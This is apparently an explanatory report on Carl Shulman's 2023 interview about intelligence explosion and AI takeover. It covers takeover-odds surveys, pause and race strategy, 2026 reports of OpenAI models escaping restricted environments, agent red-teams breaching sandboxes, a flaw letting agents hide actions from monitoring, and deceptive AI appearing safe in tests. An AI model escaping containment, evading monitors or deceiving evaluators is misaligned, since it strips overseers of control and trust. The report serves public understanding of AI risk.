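| Shulman, 2023 | AI overthrows the world's governments; no deadline | 20–25% |
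| Yudkowsky, as Shulman reported | AI takes over and kills people | 95–98% or more |
| Metaculus, as Shulman reported | AI disaster or "doom" | a few percent or less |
| Conference researchers, as Shulman reported | An outcome about as bad as human extinction | median 5% |
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | median 5% |
| Same survey, different question | The same, because people cannot control AI | median 10% |
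| 59 meeting participants, 2026 | "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" | median 25%, mean 34% |

The 2026 result supports Shulman only weakly. The organisers invited people who already took these risks seriously, and one critic complained that they had chosen guests partly for sharing a particular outlook. Even within this group, answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Some participants also thought permanent disempowerment much more likely than extinction.

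That distinction explains part of the gap between Shulman and less worried forecasters. Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, guesses that a takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of leading to human extinction within 300 years. Multiplying that by Shulman's estimate of the odds of takeover gives a 5 to 6 percent chance of extinction through takeover. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5 percent might therefore disagree with Shulman very little.

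Other disagreements are too large to explain this way. In a forecasting tournament for experts and superforecasters, the middle 90 percent of estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from less than one in a million to 37 percent, excluding seven people who answered zero. There is no record of past takeovers to check Shulman's number against, so it is best read as the judgement of someone who had thought about the details for years. He doesn't appear to have published a newer estimate.

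### Why take years instead of months

Shulman argued that, apart from competition, there was no reason to let an intelligence explosion happen over a few months instead of a couple of years. He told Patel that taking one, two or three years was clearly worth it if doing so could avert a 10 percent risk of disaster. The extra time would let people follow what the AI was doing well enough to audit it, improve security and keep physical control.

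He also worried that if AI made several centuries of discoveries in a short time, any terrible weapons among them would appear together. If AIs thought a thousand times as fast as people and had a war once in every thousand years of their own time, people would live through a war every year. Shulman saw one advantage in this speed, because governments usually neglect problems that are decades away but might agree to ban such wars if the next one could come within months.

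Shulman's claim that only competition favours speed is too strong. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might save many of them. If it could save all of them, a two-year delay would lead to about 120 million deaths. A 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 800 million deaths on average. The delay would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. The realistic threshold is much lower, because new medicines would take time to reach people. The 10 percent in his example is well above it, as long as the delay removes the risk.

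The same arithmetic applies to another of Shulman's worries. He expected people to round the risk down to zero and go ahead once safety measures had cut it to 1 percent or 0.1 percent. They might do so out of carelessness, but somebody who counts only people alive today could also have a sensible reason to stop waiting at that point, while somebody who cares about all future generations would want to keep waiting. Two governments could therefore accept the same evidence about the risk and still disagree about when to end a delay.

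### Races between companies and states

Companies might not take the extra time even if they all wanted it. Shulman imagined several developers within months of one another. Each could accept some danger now for a chance at enormous profit, or be careful and see a competitor take the same risk first. Because the careful company would give up the profit without removing much of the danger, he thought it extremely important for governments to step in, such as by requiring a safety inspection before any company trained a model larger than earlier ones by some set amount.

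Inspections might still fail if officials set the wrong standard, or weakened it because they feared that another country would catch up. But Shulman told Patel that the concentrated supply chain for advanced chips gave governments an opportunity to regulate AI globally before the danger arrived.

No major power wants to be overthrown by AI, so Shulman thought they could all gain by agreeing to slow down near the end, when the danger is greatest. But they may not believe the danger exists, or that their rivals believe it does. He therefore put great value on experiments that show whether AI systems develop hostile motives. If researchers found that a future GPT-6 was planning to take over, each government would have more reason to cooperate and would expect more cooperation from the others, since they could all see the same evidence. Patel compared this to the idea that wars are most likely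 when one side wrongly thinks the other is bluffing.

Shulman used climate change as an example of how far evidence can influence governments. After decades of study, scientists reached a firm consensus and governments increasingly acted on it, though they still did less than they should have and many American politicians continued to deny the problem. AI may be a harder case because a deceptive system would try to look safe in the tests meant to reveal the danger. Governments may also have far less time to agree.

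Even a temporary slowdown would give the competing sides time to build trust. They could set up ways to inspect each other's projects, and each side could hold back as long as the other did. Shulman thought this repeated arrangement was much more stable than a single decision about whether to race.

### When a pause is worth most

Shulman did not want companies to stop in 2023. In a 2024 interview for 80,000 Hours, he told Rob Wiblin that he supported the public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but not the earlier letter calling for a six-month pause. He thought the big question about any pause was what would happen during it.

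He expected a pause to achieve much more once AI was close to automating AI research. At that point, having six months instead of two could give developers enough time to align a system before it hacked its own servers, and clear evidence of what AI could do would bring more political support. A voluntary pause in 2023 might have used up people's willingness to stop. The most worried companies would probably have taken part, so the least worried would have gained ground. He saw the same problem between countries, especially because the letter asked for a pause in training large models but not in building chip factories and server farms.

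If construction continued during a two-year halt in training and the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, developers would have about six times as much of it when the halt ended. They could then jump suddenly to much larger models, which is close to what the pause was supposed to prevent.

Shulman told Wiblin that the best situation might be an international deal to control the pace near full automation. Failing that, he preferred a race between large blocs in which the leader was far enough ahead to spend an extra four months or more on safety. The worst situation might be a very close race between companies. He was more open to a binding pause that all the great powers supported. He also liked the 2023 US executive order that made developers report on the training of powerful models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

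*We're not ready* is more favorable to an early halt. It says a US law against training runs above roughly the current size would probably be good, even without signs of progress on international enforcement, if the law had broad public support and lasted until scientists could convincingly limit the risk.

The main weakness in Shulman's case for waiting is that people may not have time to act once the evidence is clear. He had conceded to Patel that AI's contribution to research might stay modest until AI could do nearly all of it, which would leave little warning. Treaties can take years to negotiate. The nuclear powers began negotiating a test ban in 1958 and voluntarily stopped testing, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and they didn't agree on a limited ban until 1963. If an AI agreement also took five years, negotiations would have to begin long before an intelligence explosion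 that lasted months. Governments could reasonably follow Shulman's advice against an early pause and still start preparing for a later one immediately.

The 1963 treaty also permanently banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. People who expect great benefits from AI may fear that a two-year delay would become permanent too.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

OpenAI briefly paused training twice in 2026. In August, it paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September, another model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over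 security concerns*.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI says it fixed them before training resumed. This work is a good answer to Shulman's question about what a pause is for. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in an earlier review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two groups had not verified this.

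The 11-day pause was also very short, covering about an eighth of a doubling if effective compute doubles every three months. Near full automation, with a doubling every month, the same pause would cover more than a third of a doubling, which is why Shulman wanted to save pauses for later. OpenAI's decision didn't require any competitor to stop.

Some AI leaders wanted more than this. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* discussed a slower approach, and in September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for gaining an extra year or two. His reasoning and his emphasis on coordination between companies and countries are close to Shulman's. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators might find a reason to stop, but their presence doesn't by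 itself slow development.

In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than themselves. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Wang did not go that far, but he said researchers would have to leave the "default path". Executives who call for caution still compete with one another, so their statements are better evidence that they see a danger than that they will accept a delay.

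Trump has refused to slow AI down. At a summit in Shenzhen that month, he opposed any international rules that would "control or stifle" the technology, though he said it had some bad elements and needed watching. The advantage is that the United States doesn't give up its lead while other countries continue. But Shulman wanted a lead because the leader could give up part of it to work on safety, and a government that rules out slowing down gets much less safety from being ahead.

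In September, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Shared tests and incident reports are the kind of common evidence that Shulman thought would make cooperation easier.

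After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement included this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council welcomed the understanding but warned that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommended. A promise to keep people involved would then do little to prevent the automated armies Shulman feared. None of the aims Bessent listed would limit how fast either country develops AI.

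## Who used the interview, and for what

By late 2026 executives and governments were discussing automated AI research, armies without soldiers and agreed slowdowns in terms close to Shulman's, but the similarity doesn't show that the interview persuaded them. Wiblin told his listeners in 2024 that Shulman's visions of superhuman AI had been "highly influential". No reliable count of citations to the interview exists, because academic databases mostly track papers and books, and people who borrow an idea from a podcast often name only the speaker or give no source.

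The claim that forecasters and strategists widely cited the interview can still be checked against what they wrote. This report counts a work as citing the interview only if its text, notes or acknowledgements name it. Thanking Shulman is not enough, because he had been discussing these ideas with colleagues for over a decade, and making a similar argument is even weaker evidence that a work drew on the interview.

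### Citing the interview and crediting Shulman

The clear citations are posts from June 2023 that shared the interview. On LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk, one user reposted the transcript as *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*. Several later estimates use arguments Shulman also made in the interview, but they either credit him without citing it or cite other people.

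The most direct acknowledgement comes from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. His article *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimated that converted car factories could make about a billion robots a year. It names neither Shulman nor the interview, but when Todd shared it on LessWrong under the same title, he added that it contained nothing too new for people who had followed Shulman for years.

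80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* also covers much of the same ground without mentioning Shulman.

| Work | What it shares with the interview | Whom it credits |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts, June 2023 | Passages from the transcript | The interview |
| Davidson's 2023 model | Gradual automation of AI research | Shulman, for many core ideas |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Explosive growth from automation | Shulman, for comments |
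| Todd | A billion robots a year from car factories | Shulman in general, on LessWrong only |
| *The Industrial Explosion* | AI-directed workers, robot payback times, fruit flies | Todd, for the speed of robot production |
| 80,000 Hours on feedback loops | Chip research, car factories, fruit flies | Bloom and colleagues, Todd's post, Forethought |

None of the works below the first row cites the interview, so they don't support the claim of wide citation. They do suggest that Shulman's ideas spread more widely than credit to him did. *The Industrial Explosion* even repeats his point that recovering a ten-year factory's cost in one year makes the factory ten times as expensive per robot. Shulman had advised Davidson, one of its two authors, on Davidson's 2023 model, so the two versions of the argument probably share an origin, but Davidson could have heard it long before the interview.

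AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, tells a story similar to Shulman's but relies on different evidence. It predicts AI with superhuman coding ability in 2027 and general superintelligence in 2028. It bases the coding forecast on METR's time horizons, which METR had not yet published when Shulman spoke to Patel. Written supplements explain the forecasts, which makes the scenario easier to cite than a long conversation.

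For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers whether they had read AI 2027 and how its scenario compared with their own expectations. They described the scenario to anyone who didn't know it. The questions show that the interviewers expected people to recognise AI 2027, but one questionnaire isn't enough to tell what most researchers read.

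The host, Dwarkesh Patel, has the best-documented change of mind. He wrote that no part of his worldview was the same after talking to Shulman, and said that part 2 had affected it more than any other episode, though he was also promoting his own podcast.

### What the first readers said

Many of the early comments on LessWrong were about Shulman's method. One reader liked the comparison with computer chips because the data could have contradicted Shulman's argument. If chip performance had doubled less often than the research effort behind it, the same calculation would have been evidence against an intelligence explosion.

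The same reader was interested in the claim that the explosion begins before AI reaches human level, but asked how anyone would know it had begun. If any technology that helps people improve computers counts, the explosion could have started with the first digital computer. The reader also thought Shulman had not fully answered Patel's point that a researcher needs a whole portfolio of skills. Both were good questions that economists were still working on three years later.

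Another exchange concerned the mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Good had imagined a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. A commenter thought Shulman had reversed this idea by putting the explosion before such a machine. Someone else replied that Good had only chosen a condition strong enough to make the explosion certain. Good's argument doesn't rule out weaker machines starting one, so it doesn't contradict Shulman's.

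The most serious objection came from a commenter who wrote that even if lie detectors and staged tests kept AI from seizing power, a powerful civilisation would still answer to humans, who can become addicted, believe absurd conspiracy theories or settle on bad values. AI trained on human approval would be under pressure to exploit those weaknesses, so the techniques in the interview might replace an obvious disaster with one that nobody noticed.

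Shulman replied that trustworthy AI would make careful thinking much easier. People could have many AI systems cross-examine one another, check them for consistency and score their forecasts, on philosophical as well as scientific questions. He expected this to bring people's views much closer together. The critic remained doubtful, partly because people understand how philosophy makes progress less well than they understand how science works, and wanted a detailed written account.

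People can check a forecast against what happens, but they have no comparable test for an answer about what is worth valuing. If AI systems all agreed on such an answer, they might share a mistake from their training.

Another reader had hoped for a solution to alignment and was disappointed to hear a version of the familiar plan of using weaker AI to help align stronger AI. Shulman replied that the conversation was already very long, and that he had focused on the intelligence explosion and the mechanics of takeover because people discussed them too little. He planned to say more about alignment and about societies shared by humans and AI in later podcasts.

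The contributor who posted part 2 on the EA Forum chose passages on the odds of takeover, detecting deception, climate change as a precedent for cooperation, interest rates and Shulman's working methods. The contributor kept his qualification that the odds varied "depending on the day", but quoted the estimate without testing it. That is fair for a selection of highlights, but it added no evidence for the number.

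### When later writers did the sums

The car-factory estimate shows what can happen when somebody writes such an argument down. Shulman had started with 60 million cars and assumed that all their mass could go into robots. Todd used 90 million cars of 1,500 kg and robots of 80 kg, and assumed that half the capacity would be lost in the conversion:

90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 / 80 kg = 840 million robots a year.

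He rounded this to a billion and thought the conversion might take less than five years. He also warned that it could take much longer and that a missing part, such as a sensor, could hold up production.

Todd then estimated the cost. Humanoids cost about $100,000 each, and he assumed that every doubling of production would cut the cost by 20 percent. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, which gives

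$100,000 × 0.8^10 = $10,700.

A $10,000 robot that works continuously for three years costs about 40 cents an hour before maintenance and electricity. Todd assumed that maintenance would cost a third of the purchase price each year, which roughly doubles the hourly cost.

A LessWrong reader thought this estimate was far too low. A car driven almost continuously would cover about a million miles in three years, 22 times as far as an average American car, and would wear out several engines and transmissions. If ordinary maintenance costs 10 percent of the purchase price each year, continuous use would raise that to 220 percent, or $2.50 an hour for a $10,000 robot. Todd expected the total cost to fall below a dollar an hour, but with maintenance this high it couldn't, unless robots became much cheaper or sturdier. Even so, a robot costing $3 an hour would undercut a worker costing $25 an hour,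 so companies would still want as many as they could get.

Other readers pointed out that a humanoid has more motors and joints than a car, and that car buyers would still want cars. Todd replied that converting half the factories would still produce half a billion robots, and accepted that the extra complexity might halve that number. Even the lower figure may be too high, since Denain and Rivière later compared factory floor space and estimated only 54 million a year.

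The 80,000 Hours article on feedback loops later widened the estimate to between 100 million and a billion robots a year. Its note refers to the author's earlier post and to *The Industrial Explosion*, which cites Todd's post on robot production, so the three estimates are not independent.

*The Industrial Explosion* made Shulman's other robot calculation more explicit. It puts a manual worker's pay at $40,000 a year and assumes a robot would be six times as productive, because it would work day and night and be better than average at the job. A $100,000 robot would then produce $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. The estimate rises to one or two years because the robots' output would also have to cover the cost of new factories, and falls to about a year if AI replaces the engineers and managers.

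Davidson and Hadshar make a small arithmetic error. They say robots would produce six times as much in two years as in five months, more than enough to cover a fivefold rise in costs. The correct multiple is 4.8 (24/5), which is slightly too low. The error hardly affects their final estimate, because they expect AI to halve construction costs and they give this method less weight than a comparison of factories' output with the value of their equipment. They also call the work a rough research note.

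A less obvious mistake entered the figures on chip research. Shulman told Patel that each doubling of research effort had produced four or five *doublings* of computing performance, which is a 16- to 32-fold increase. The 80,000 Hours article says that each doubling of investment produced a *fivefold* increase. It also says, correctly, that an 18-fold rise in research effort accompanied a millionfold rise in transistor counts. These statements can't both be right, because 18-fold growth is 4.17 doublings, and even at the 5.6-fold increase calculated in the article's notes,

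5.6^4.17 ≈ 1,300,

which is nowhere near a million.

The notes show that the mistake came from applying the value of β for the semiconductor industry's productivity, 0.4, to computing power. *The Industrial Explosion* used the value for Moore's law from the same table by Bloom and colleagues, 0.2, which gives 1/0.2, or five doublings. Shulman's spoken figure was therefore closer to the chip record than the article's figure, although the article's detailed references made the mistake easy to find.

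### What a transcript can and cannot do

In the interview, Shulman publicly laid out reasoning that had mostly circulated in private. One LessWrong reader looked for something Shulman had written about AI speeding up research before reaching human level, and found nothing. Patel's questions also led Shulman to concede points that a polished paper might have left out, such as that the gains from automation could arrive mostly at the end.

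But a listener can't tell from a confident answer whether the speaker has checked the figure. At one point Patel recalled that transistor density had grown 35 percent a year and the number of researchers 7 percent. Shulman replied, "Something in the vicinity, yeah," and gave his ratio of four to five. Here the numbers agree:

ln(1.35) / ln(1.07) = 4.4.

Shulman's calculation about young mammals was off by a factor of two, and neither he nor Dwarkesh Patel noticed. A reviewer with time to redo it probably would have caught the error.

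The references are also hard to trace. Shulman named the paper on progress in machine learning but was unsure whether it was Besiroglu's thesis, and he recalled DeepMind's staff numbers from its public filings. He usually said where a number came from, but people who repeat the number can leave out the source.

The AI Prophecy Index, an anonymous website that scores predictions, compares "Shulman's 6-month claim" about spending on training with data from Epoch and finds that they agree closely. Shulman attributed that figure to Epoch in the interview. Newer Epoch data can show whether the trend continued, but the agreement is weak evidence of Shulman's skill as a forecaster, because he was reporting a measurement of recent years. Epoch is the source to cite for the growth rate, and Shulman for the conclusions he drew from it.

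### The 2024 conversations

Shulman returned to the subject a year later in two conversations on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Wiblin and Harris (2024) published the first, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, on 27 June. The conversations last 4 hours 15 minutes and 2 hours 21 minutes, according to the video listing *The economy and national security after AGI*. Together they are about 45 minutes longer than the interview with Patel.

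The first conversation is about what would happen to the economy if AI could do the work of top professionals on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, one cent of electricity would run such a machine for five hours. Five hours of medical advice or scientific research can cost hundreds of dollars today. With that much to gain, companies would rush to make chips, and the supply of outstanding AI researchers could quickly grow from 10,000 to 10 million.

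The economic case doesn't depend on matching the brain's efficiency. The 80,000 Hours article on feedback loops puts the cost of running a current AI chip at about $2 an hour. If one chip could do the work, five hours would cost $10, a thousand times as much as in Shulman's example but still far less than a professional charges. But it's hard to know whether one chip could do the work, which Shulman also assumed in 2023 without testing.

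Wiblin spent more time on economists' doubts than Patel had. He asked why growth wasn't already speeding up if such a transformation was coming, whether the economy could really double so quickly, and whether extra intelligence would bring smaller and smaller benefits. He also asked whether people would accept such a large physical transformation of their environment, and whether they would demand more safety as they got richer. Shulman and Wiblin then discussed the moral status of AI systems, which Shulman had mentioned to Patel when explaining what his takeover estimate left out.

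On national security, the 2024 conversations added more about policy than about how a war or takeover might unfold. The policy material was mainly Shulman's views on pauses and races.

The second conversation is mainly about government and returns to the worry that people would be the weak point. Shulman's example was the COVID-19 pandemic, when he thought a trustworthy AI adviser could have told leaders which appointments or rule changes would bring a vaccine sooner, how many lives that would save, and how much economic damage it would prevent. He thought leaders could make such disastrous mistakes only because the knowledge available to them was so badly corrupted. He also thought the same advisers could help a society prepare even for an engineered pandemic.

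This is a better answer to the LessWrong critic than his short reply in 2023, at least for questions like vaccines, where people can later compare the advice with the results. It also assumes that leaders want the outcome the public wants. Accurate advice would be just as useful to a leader who wanted to avoid blame or stay in office.

In the 2024 conversations, Shulman explains more fully how an economy and a government might work after AI takes over most jobs. The 2023 interview still appears to be his fullest public statement on takeoff and takeover, because it covers the whole process from investment to loss of control.
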